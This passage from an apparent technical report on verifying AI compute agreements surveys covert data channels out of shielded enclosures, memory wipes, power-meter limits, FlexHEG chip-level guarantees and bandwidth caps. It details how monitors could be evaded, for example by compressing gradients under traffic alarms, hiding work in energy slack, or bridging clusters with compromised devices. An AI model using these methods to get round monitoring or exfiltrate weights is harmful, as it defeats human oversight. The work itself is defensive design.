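| Radio | 300,000 bits per second at very close range, 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, radio noise, listening antennas |
| Sound in air | 800,000 at 0.7 m, 180,000 at 6 m | Metal sheets, bends in air ducts, sensors |
| Sound in solids | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts |
| Power lines | At least several million | Filters, electrical noise |
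| Cooling water | 4 million, as sound through layers of steel and water | A break in the water column, grounding |
| Hidden fibre | Hundreds of billions on an ordinary data link | Inspection, control of all light leaving the enclosure |
| People | A whole model on one portable disk | Guards, cameras, controlled access |

A steel sheet one millimetre thick blocks almost all of a radio signal at the frequencies that matter. The weak points are the doors and the openings for air, water and cables. MIRI would fit each opening with a duct that has at least two right-angle turns, which would also weaken ultrasound. Some enclosures built to an American intelligence standard reduce radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. An enclosure around AI racks would have trouble matching this, because it has to let through strong airflow, heavy power cables and many optical fibres.

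Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals along a pipe. MIRI proposes letting the water fall through open air into a transparent tank, which breaks the column of water, and grounding the water in the tank. Inspectors can also see whether anyone has run a cable through the pipe.

For optical links, the verifier can install its own transceivers at the enclosure's edge. They resend all outgoing data with a fresh laser, as the prover's re-timing device resends the hashes. A sealed inference pod needs only a handful, but a training pod would need hundreds, which would cost several percent as much as the monitored servers.

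The fastest way to get bulk data around the interlock is to carry it out by hand, because a technician could fit a whole model in a pocket. The *System overview* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and every device they touch.

MIRI leaves out heat and magnetism because they are too slow to export a model. In one experiment, a magnetic signal carried 40 bits per second through a metal cage over 1.5 metres. That rate would transmit about 430 kilobytes in a day, roughly the text of a novel.

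### How shielding and noise limit a signal

The verifier can't foresee every code that a hidden transmitter might use, but the Shannon–Hartley theorem limits them all:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR).

*C* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry data reliably. *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. If the signal and noise have equal power, log₂(1 + 1) is 1, so a band one gigahertz wide can carry up to a billion bits per second.

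MIRI calculates how weak the signal must be to hold that band to 1,000 bits per second. The logarithm then has to equal 1,000 divided by a billion, or 10⁻⁶, which gives

SNR = 2^(0.000001) − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, so the signal must be about 62 dB below it.

Shielding weakens a covert signal, and a jammer adds noise. The sender has to transmit faintly, because sensors would detect a strong signal. Inspections make powerful transmitters and sensitive antennas risky to install.

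Jamming could also help the sender by hiding a faint signal. But the verifier knows exactly what noise it generated, so it can subtract that noise from what its sensor receives. Ordinary radio equipment has reduced its own noise by 39 dB this way. The verifier can also switch the jammer off for brief, unpredictable moments and listen. This works particularly well against sound, which travels too slowly for a sender to react in time.

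MIRI's formula adds the effects of shielding and noise. If sensors kept a signal 22 dB below the noise and a wall weakened it by another 40 dB, the total would be 62 dB. This assumes that the wall doesn't weaken the noise too. In MIRI's example design, the jammer is inside the enclosure, so the assumption holds only for incoming signals, which pass through the wall before they meet the noise. An outgoing signal passes through the wall together with the noise, and both lose the same share of their power. The wall then weakens the signal only relative to other noise at the outside receiver. A second jammer outside would correct this, but it could interfere with nearby radio equipment.

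Small channels add up quickly when an enclosure has many power cables. A filter must let through the 60-hertz current that runs the servers, and commercial filters also pass frequencies up to several thousand hertz. MIRI calculates that a 10,000-hertz band with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise could carry about 67,000 bits per second. The example enclosure's 64 power cables could together carry 4.3 million bits per second. MIRI expects added noise to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry a total of 3,200.

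### When a few thousand bits per second are too many

MIRI accepts leaks of a few kilobits per second because eliminating them would cost far more. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 560 billion bits. Moving it at 5,000 bits per second would take about three and a half years. A link that slow is also useless for training methods that constantly exchange gradients between machines.

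The three and a half years apply to one link, but MIRI's limit of around a kilobit per second is for each rack or pod. Its example enclosure holds eight NVL72 racks with 576 accelerators in total, so a data centre with 200,000 accelerators would need about 350 enclosures. If each enclosure leaked a different part of the same model at 5,000 bits per second, together they could leak the whole model in less than four days. The data would still have to get out of the building, so a second barrier at the building's edge would help. But the verifier has to set a limit for the whole site as well as for each pod.

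A slow link is also enough if the model is already inside and the prover only wants to use it. At 16 to 32 bits per token, the earlier estimate for hidden inference, 5,000 bits per second can carry 150 to 300 tokens per second. A secret research group could send in a page of instructions in seconds and later receive a page of results just as quickly, even if the work in between occupied thousands of accelerators for a week. The *System overview* lists what covert work is practical at a given bandwidth as an open question.

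### Inspections

Inspectors could check most pods from the outside without interrupting work, for example by switching on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measuring what escapes. Opening a server takes it out of service for a while but can reveal an undeclared disk or antenna. X-rays can show whether a component differs from a known good one, and manufacturers already use them this way to find counterfeits.

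Finding a device built into an innocent-looking component may require taking the hardware apart in a laboratory and destroying it. MIRI gives the example of destroying ten racks, worth about $4 million each. By the sampling formula used for records, finding nothing in those ten would give inspectors 95% confidence only that no more than about 26% of the racks contained such a device. If 1% did, inspectors would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding one. A prover interested in short answers may need only one altered rack. Destroying selected small parts instead of whole racks would allow a larger sample for the same money.

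Uncertainty about the inspectors' abilities could also deter the prover. MIRI suggests that the verifier reveal only a minimum sensitivity for its sensors and keep the true figure secret. This would be hard to combine with the *System overview*'s rule that both sides check that the sensors behave as specified. The prover would want to know exactly what a rival's equipment can pick up inside its data centre.

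### How strong is the evidence for these defences?

MIRI puts the parts for one eight-rack enclosure at $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. Parts for 350 enclosures would cost between $12 million and $53 million. The range is wide mainly because makers of high-security power filters assemble them largely by hand, and nobody knows what mass production would cost. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, and destroying ten racks once would add $40 million.

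Both this estimate and the claim that the defender has the advantage rest on a three-week survey of the literature. The defender is said to have the advantage because a covert adversary must stay hidden every time, but the *System overview* concedes that the adversary can build a replica of the installation and practise in secret until a method works reliably. The adversary also needs to find only one medium that the survey overlooked, and MIRI invites others to look for gaps in its list.

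MIRI says that the parties to an agreement would probably want to build a prototype and have a team attack it first. No such test of the combined defences appears to have been published by early December 2026. The *System overview*, written after the survey, still lists a hardware demonstration of the jamming method and red-team attacks as future work. The individual parts are well understood, since engineers have sold enclosures and filters for decades, but how much leaks from a working AI pod fitted with all of them is unknown.

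### Wiping the memory

A secret task needs memory for its program, data and intermediate results. If the operator regularly wiped a pod and then reloaded only declared models through the interlock, the task would lose its progress each time. But the prover's own computers would do the wiping, so the verifier needs proof that they did it.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes Amodo Design's experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a seed, from which the prover's machine calculates a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A prover that kept a secret file would have had to leave out some hashes, and would need to recalculate them when asked. In Amodo Design's settings, the main processor could compute about 40,900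 hashes in the one millisecond allowed, but replacing a missing value would take at least 65,536.

The engineers first ran a basic version on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory. They then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 accelerators and used them to estimate that wiping the working memory of one server tray in NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. This figure corrects their original analysis, which left out part of the security requirement.

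Disks take much longer. A disk rated at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 in a test over a full terabyte, so the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might help. Another option is to keep the disks outside the sealed pod, though files would then have to cross the interlock more often.

A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the operator's computing time, plus the time to reload. A prover with a hidden link of 5,000 bits per second could carry only 54 megabytes of progress out of the pod between wipes, far too little to save the state of a large training run. However, the operating system and drivers needed for the wipe take up some memory, which stays unwiped. samdorey expects this to be less than one gibibyte, but a full gibibyte would be about 20 times what the hidden link could save in a day. Network switches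 also have memory, and Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it. All devices that can exchange data must be wiped at the same time, or the prover could move a file from one to another.

### Leaving no room for other work

A wipe shows only what was in memory at one moment. *notes on software based compute usage verification* explores memory exhaustion, in which the verifier keeps the free memory full of its own data so that other work never has enough space. If an accelerator is idle, the verifier would repeatedly ask it for a calculation that uses all of this data.

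The main difficulty is that the prover could move some of the data elsewhere. The notes use rounded figures for an H100, which has about 100 gigabytes of memory and can read it at roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second. An accelerator with all its data still in memory can therefore read everything in about 0.03 seconds. If the prover had moved 10 gigabytes to a disk, fetching them back at 10 gigabytes per second would take one second, and the verifier would notice the delay. But the prover might also let the server's main processor do part of the calculation, and according to the notes, it is much less certain that timing would reveal this. The notes include a warning that they may contain major errors, and their method for an accelerator doing permitted work depends on cryptography too slow to use in practice.

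A short timing test could also show where data is stored. According to the *System overview*, reading memory in the same server takes 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes about one to two microseconds. Its author knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably tell the two apart. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) combines such a test with calculations that measure how busy the chip is, without relying on trusted firmware. These tests run on the prover's own accelerators and indicate only how the chip behaves while they run.

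### Accounting for the chips' capacity

Another approach is to add up all the work the chips could have done and subtract what the operator can explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator doesn't have to explain every operation, as long as the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. If checks confirmed 90% of the capacity of 200,000 accelerators, the unconfirmed 10% would equal 20,000 accelerators working full time. That might be small enough to verify a rule against the largest training runs, but not a ban on all secret research.

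The interlock's records provide much of the evidence. For example, the batch sizes that recomputation confirms help show how busy the accelerators were. The *System overview* suggests simulating the hardware to estimate how many tokens it could have produced, then comparing that estimate with the number it did produce. If a pod could have produced twice as many, it was either partly idle or doing something else.

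An operator could hide secret work by overstating how much computation its declared work required, which Baker and colleagues describe as an inflated compute claim. Training programs often calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, so a chip can legitimately perform more operations than the task needs. An operator could declare the repeated calculations, skip them, and use the time for secret work. Recomputing the final output wouldn't reveal this, because the output would be the same either way.

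### What a power meter can show

A meter on the power supply measures the machine's energy use without relying on the prover's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so the total should put an upper limit on how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how tight this limit is when the prover tries to cheat.

The energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying numbers that make many transistors switch. A prover can run its declared work in a way that uses little energy, let the verifier assume it uses more, and put the saved energy toward hidden work.

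Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out as a share of the machine's capacity, β. Two limits apply. The hidden work can use only the energy that the verifier might attribute to declared work or to overhead such as idle power, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, β is the smaller of

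energy: *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + overhead

time: (1 − *h*) × γ.

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, *r*_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. If the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the measured costs are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51. The overhead term is about 0.26, and 8-bit hidden work runs twice as fast, so γ is 2. The worst case is a machine with 42% of its capacity in declared use:

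energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16.

The result can exceed 1 because β measures hidden operations relative to the machine's capacity in the slower, declared format. A meter reading therefore can't rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in the whole period doing only declared work.

The A100 figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, and a real cheater may not be able to reach it. In one test, a cheating run drew the same total energy as an honest run while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

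Further knowledge lowers the upper limit. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Repeating the declared work shows its energy cost, to within a small assumed error | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
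| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, because speed and voltage affect the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of confirming the speed is ready for use, and without one the limit stays at about 1. The third row replaces the lowest-energy operation, which multiplies zeros and computes nothing useful, with 8-bit calculations on real text. These needed about five times as much energy, but the researchers tested only two configurations, and other useful work may need less. The 0.059 therefore depends on particular assumptions, and a treaty couldn't rely on it as a general limit.

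A rule aimed only at secret training would help somewhat. Training a frontier model very probably needs a 16-bit format, so the limit in the first row would fall from 1.16 to 0.66.

An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions. MIRI wants to aim jammers at the same racks, so the verifier would need to subtract their noise or listen when they pause. Kimpson and colleagues leave such combinations to future work. They measured energy with the A100's built-in counter. A meter on the power supply would also pick up cooling and conversion losses, which would make it easier to hide work.

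They give no limit for a whole data centre, because a prover can choose how to spread declared work across the machines. As a rough illustration, if each of 200,000 accelerators hid 5.9% of its capacity, the total would equal 11,800 accelerators, compared with the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3. To train one large model with that capacity, the prover would also have to move data between many pods, where taps on the links could detect it, but thousands of small, separate tasks would not need that traffic.

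## Could each accelerator carry its own interlock?

Power meters and memory wipes give only indirect evidence of what an accelerator was doing. A more direct approach is to put a small processor beside the accelerator and route all of the accelerator's incoming and outgoing data through it. David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed this idea under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out a first full design, and a three-part series revised it in April 2025.

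The small processor, called the guarantee processor, shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory, and the enclosure detects attempts to open it. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the guarantee processor could either report how the owner used the chip or block uses that break a rule. "Flexible" means that the parties can change the rules by updating software, without replacing the hardware.

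### What the processor can see and block

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare several ways to connect the guarantee processor and favour an interlock for the more demanding rules. The interlock is the accelerator's only path for data and instructions, so the guarantee processor can inspect both. The processor may also be able to read the accelerator's memory, built-in activity counters and power use. It enforces a rule by stopping traffic or, in the 2024 design, any instruction it hasn't marked as permitted. The accelerator can largely remain a black box, which makes it easier to use the same design with chips from different manufacturers.

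Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. Each interlock counts its accelerator's operations, starting from zero after the accelerator has been off long enough to lose the data in its memory. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches a list of how many operations each accelerator has contributed so far. The receiving interlock merges this list with its own and keeps the higher number for each accelerator.

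The list prevents double counting. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back, the list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. A single running total would count A's work twice and give 5,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes up only about 30 megabytes.

An operator could try to get around the limit by stopping a run, saving the model outside and bringing it back as "training data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlocks accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or has held its hash for some time, such as three months. A run ten times the limit would then need nine such waits, or more than two years in total.

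The weakest step is counting the operations on the local accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can do this, for example from the accelerator's counters or its power use. But the counters belong to a chip that the verifier may not trust, and the A100 measurements described earlier show how much work a power reading can miss. In a stronger method, the operator declares each operation and the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be about as fast as one of the 192 main computing blocks in a Blackwell chip, NVIDIA's newest when they wrote. They estimate that developing the language for these declarations and the system that checks them would take about 20 person-years.

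### Reusing the network card

The closer an interlock sits to the accelerator's core, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power needed to encrypt all the traffic on each path of an H100, assuming about 75 operations per byte.

| Path | Speed | Encryption, as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes per second | 11% |
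| Direct links to nearby accelerators (NVLink) | 900 gigabytes per second | 3% |
| Connection towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 gigabytes per second | 0.5% |

Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead of the accelerator, but they would still have to match the speed of its connections. One H100's NVLink connections can carry 7,200 gigabits per second, which is 12 times the estimated chatbot traffic leaving a data centre with 200,000 accelerators.

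Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend starting with the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards handle up to 800 gigabits per second and have encryption hardware and programmable processors. They can also read an accelerator's memory directly. Amazon already uses its own cards, called Nitro, to keep customers' virtual machines apart, and is fitting its own cards to NVL72 racks, so a company other than the chipmaker could build the interlock. Large cloud companies would still have to adapt their networking and encryption systems to it, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

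NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so in an NVL72 rack, an interlock on the card has much the same blind spot as a tap outside the rack. Reading the accelerators' memory could partly make up for this. But the readings pass through several components on the way to the card, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify them.

### Admitting chips to a cluster

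A guarantee processor can also control which chips work together, by controlling the keys that encrypt the links between them. The method uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key but only that device can decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne describe seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from this plan where its own data will go.
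3. It asks an approval service for permission and for the recipients' public keys, or looks up the keys in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

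A chip outside the plan can receive the traffic but can't read it. If the processors have to use the approval service, the service can refuse a cluster that is too large. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes a stricter version, in which each chip can connect only to a fixed group. This is similar to the limits on links between groups of chips covered in the next section. A fixed group is awkward to maintain because broken chips need replacing.

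AI programs often send the same data to many accelerators, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. This saves work, but one compromised recipient could then read everything the sender sends to the group and forge messages in the sender's name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use a private key, which the recipients don't have, to sign a hash of what they have sent. This would expose forged messages but wouldn't stop the compromised device from reading real ones.

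Some network switches add up gradients in transit, which they can't do with encrypted data, so these switches would need guarantee processors of their own.

### Rules that travel with the chip

An interlock at the edge of a building helps the verifier discover a violation afterwards. A guarantee processor can stop a training run before it exceeds a limit, or halt it until the developer has run a required safety test. Petrie and colleagues argue in the 2025 overview that prevention matters most when the threat of punishment doesn't work, because the violator is either indifferent to it or a state powerful enough to resist it. The edge designs assume a covert adversary, who is neither indifferent to punishment nor a state powerful enough to resist it.

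The rules also stay with the chip if someone moves it. An edge interlock has no effect on an accelerator that a smuggler takes to another building, but a guarantee processor could require a new licence every three months and shut the accelerator down without one. The licence has to expire by itself because an owner could block a "stop" signal. The processor could also estimate roughly where the chip is by timing a message to a server at a known place. And it could encrypt a model's weights so that any copy, including a stolen one, would run only on approved chips.

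Whoever can change these rules has a lot of power over the chips' owners. To stop one government from using that power alone, the processor could accept only updates signed by enough of the participating states. The designers also consider a minimum set of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, but if those minimum rules had a flaw, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

The chip cannot detect some violations. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them outside the chips into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so a lower limit could partly counter this workaround.

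### Sealing an accelerator

All of this depends on the enclosure, because the owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering that an inspector will find later. Petrie and Aarne think seals, locks and cameras could provide this within one to three years. If the processor must enforce rules against an owner who openly breaks them, the enclosure must also destroy the chip's secret keys, and preferably disable the chip, before the attacker gets in.

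A fine mesh of wires embedded in the walls can reveal a break-in, because cutting or drilling through it changes its electrical properties. A battery keeps the sensors that measure those properties running when the power is off. When the sensors detect an intrusion, capacitors could send a damaging surge through the accelerator. A newly designed chip could instead contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently and that disable the chip once closed.

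IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. But these devices produce far less heat than an AI accelerator, which can give off up to 1,200 watts. According to the 2024 report's calculations, a copper wall two centimetres thick would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. An accelerator's enclosure therefore needs a thinner wall, or openings that let air or coolant through but keep tools out.

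Repairs are another difficulty. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but it holds more parts that can fail. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate used earlier for Meta's training cluster, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have a failure about once a month. Some failures wouldn't require opening the rack, and spare accelerators inside could replace some of the broken ones. Enclosing each accelerator separately makes replacement easier but requires many more enclosures.

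Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they don't know how much each successful attack would cost. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building the protection into the chip, with many security blocks spread across it so that several of them control each path for data or computation. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor. The circuits of advanced chips are also too fine for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. But this protection has to be part of the chip's original design, so it can't protect accelerators that companies have already bought.

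### Chip or building?

| | Interlock at the building's edge | Interlock at each accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Not covered without additional taps | Covered if the interlock is on every link; a network card misses NVLink |
| Effect on a violation | Detects it afterwards, by sampling | Can stop it in advance |
| Trust | Each side supplies processors and watches the other's | Both sides trust the same guarantee processor and enclosure |
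| Physical protection | The whole building | Every enclosure |
| Time to deploy | Possibly several months for the first devices | About 2 to 8 years |

The range in the last row combines two estimates by Petrie and Aarne. They expect deployment to take two to four years if existing accelerators are easy to adapt. Otherwise, chipmakers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. In that case, a chipmaker that started in December 2026 would finish the transition between 2030 and 2034. The edge interlock is more realistic for an agreement that has to work within a year or two.

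Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. They have no firm price for each finished unit, but suggest that in typical scenarios AI developers would accept a 1 or 2% increase in cost. Even 1% is about a hundred times the estimated share for taps at the edge, though that estimate leaves out guards and a full gateway.

Both sides also have to trust the guarantee processor, whereas Cankaya's gateway design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. To build that trust, FlexHEG's designers would publish the processor's design, inspect random samples and perhaps have three processors from different manufacturers vote on each decision. The trusted part could be small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that open-source processors are far slower than the best AI hardware, but a guarantee processor needs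 only a fraction of an accelerator's speed. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the technology's most distinctive advantages in agreements between states, where this trust is also hardest to establish.

A gateway at the edge handles traffic for thousands of accelerators, so an attacker who defeats it could open a path out for all of them, unless a second gateway at each pod catches the traffic. Defeating one FlexHEG enclosure exposes only the accelerators inside it. That may be enough to steal a model's weights, but an attacker who wants to evade a licence rule across a whole fleet could have to defeat thousands or even millions of enclosures.

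Limits on cluster size are easier to evade. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If an operator divided 100,000 accelerators into ten approved clusters, one compromised device in each might let the operator train a single model across all ten, provided the links between those devices were fast enough. The verifier would then have to find ten compromised devices among 100,000.

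The two approaches can also interfere with each other. If guarantee processors encrypt the links between pods and don't keep the session keys, then, as with secure enclaves, nobody can decrypt recordings from taps on those links for a later check.

### What the designers concluded, and progress since

Davidad's original plan was more ambitious than the 2025 version. The chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The plan required software without exploitable flaws. In a talk titled *flexHEG*, Davidad argued that such software is possible, citing HACMS, an American military research project from the 2010s.

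By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Davidad, thought key parts of this plan were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Many safety rules are too imprecise for a chip to check automatically, and nobody could justify fully trusting a device that had never been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owned the chips and where they were. A FlexHEG agreement would therefore need some of the same inspections and chip tracking as an agreement based on edge interlocks.

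*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A proof of concept costing less than $5,000 per unit was already under way, but it wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures power use. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a complete system, with an interlock and a tamper-responsive enclosure around a frontier accelerator.

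Progress in 2026 has come mainly from companies wanting to protect their own models and data. In July, Prem AI launched Enclave, which encrypts data across a whole GPU cluster instead of a single machine (Mitchell, 2026, *Prem launches Enclave for secure sovereign AI clusters*). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that run only approved, signed code and decrypt data only inside the chip. Cankaya and colleagues also cite TamperSec, a project on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. A FlexHEG system could use all of these features, but it would also need a way to convince a rival state that they work as claimed.

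## Would a cap on bandwidth do the job more simply?

The interlocks described so far inspect or record traffic so that someone can explain it. A bandwidth cap only limits how much data can cross a link in a given time, so the verifier needs no hashes, stored conversations or recomputation, and the traffic can stay encrypted.

A bandwidth cap on the links between pods would let an operator serve a model to customers but make it impractical to train a large one. A cap on everything that leaves a cluster would slow the theft of a model's weights. The second cap has to be much stricter relative to the size of the model. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, a ten-hour wait for every exchange of gradients may be enough to discourage training, but a thief who needs only ten hours to copy the weights will probably succeed.

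### Caps between pods

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed that manufacturers give each chip fast connections to only a small "fixed set" of other chips, for example 128. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to chips already in use. The operator arranges them in pods with fast internal links, and a switch sets each pod's outside link to either normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, or about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors can check the switch in person and by camera without learning anything about the model or the data.

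The cap works because training usually requires pods to exchange gradients after every step. If the gradients take up *N* bytes and the link carries *W* bytes per second in each direction, one exchange takes at least

*N* / *W* seconds.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A training step takes about 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second to keep up. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take 75 days, and training would be about a million times slower. A common way of averaging gradients takes almost twice as long. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) gives the minimum time for this method with *R* machines as 2*N*(1 − 1/*R*)/*W* + ε, where ε is the delay on the link.

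Inference needs far less bandwidth than training. By the 2024 estimate, a pod of 128 H100s running the same model reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

A violator wouldn't train in the ordinary way, however. It could let each pod train alone for *H* steps between exchanges and compress the data by a factor *c*. If a step takes *t* seconds, the pod then needs only

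*N* / (*c* × *H* × *t*) bytes per second.

With *c* and *H* both at 100, the Llama model needs about 13 megabytes per second. The suggested cap of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) would still slow this training about a hundredfold, while leaving just enough bandwidth for inference.

The same cap would make an honest operator wait 75 days to load the model. The proposed remedy is to allow normal speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A violator could use those periods to exchange training results, but at 6.2 seconds per step, each pod would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. The switch could also allow normal speed only for incoming data, since loading a model doesn't require sending anything out.

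Faster inference is a bigger problem for the suggested 1-megabit cap. At the speed of the 256-accelerator pod used in earlier examples, 128 accelerators would produce more than 190,000 tokens per second. That is 3.3 megabits per second with no formatting around the tokens, and about 385 megabits per second with today's formatting. The cap was only an illustration, but a usable one would have to be higher, which would also let a violator send more data.

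### Tests on real hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on their two servers, each of which had two A100s. A program on each server reported its traffic every 15 seconds. It raised an alarm if traffic stayed above 1 megabyte per second or exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour.

Ordinary training easily set off the alarm, at 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, both for a model that uses all its parameters for every token and for one that uses only some. Text generation stayed far below the limit. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second with only one request every two seconds, so a busier image service would exceed the limit. Video generation needed less bandwidth because each clip took so long to compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping many pods text-only and monitoring the others more closely.

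The DiLoCo run described earlier also set off the alarm. Its servers exchanged data only occasionally, in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, but spreading the bursts out would still have set it off. An ordinary run's 10 terabytes take about 1.4 hours to send at 2 gigabytes per second. Spread over the same time, DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would average 20 megabytes per second, 20 times the alarm level.

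Compression might have hidden them. One method, CocktailSGD, made gradients 117 times smaller without hurting results when researchers fine-tuned an existing model. The same reduction here would bring the average down to about 0.17 megabytes per second and the hourly total to 0.6 gigabytes, both too low to set off an alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't try this and describe their DiLoCo test as a naive attempt at evasion. The test also used a model with only 8 billion parameters. A larger model would be harder to hide because it has more data to exchange.

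The monitoring program ran on the prover's own servers, so the prover could falsify its reports. A separate device that enforces a hard limit would be more secure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of each server tray. They call the work a success but give no speeds or test results. The limit would be secure only if the prover could not reprogram the cards.

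### Can training get by with less communication?

Methods like DiLoCo are the main threat to caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that these methods undermine the premise of fixed sets, and that the long-term usefulness of fixed sets is increasingly questionable.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. In simulations of models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* notes, streaming lowers the peaks in traffic but doesn't reduce the total. Streaming would therefore help a violator avoid an alarm triggered by bursts, but not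 one triggered by total traffic over an hour.

Whether such links are too slow for training depends on the cap, and proposed caps differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The highest comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology. The table applies each cap to a pod training the 405-billion-parameter model. The last column assumes hundredfold compression and 100 steps between exchanges, as above. It also assumes that pods keep training while they exchange data.

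| Proposal | Cap in each direction | One ordinary exchange | Slowdown with low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
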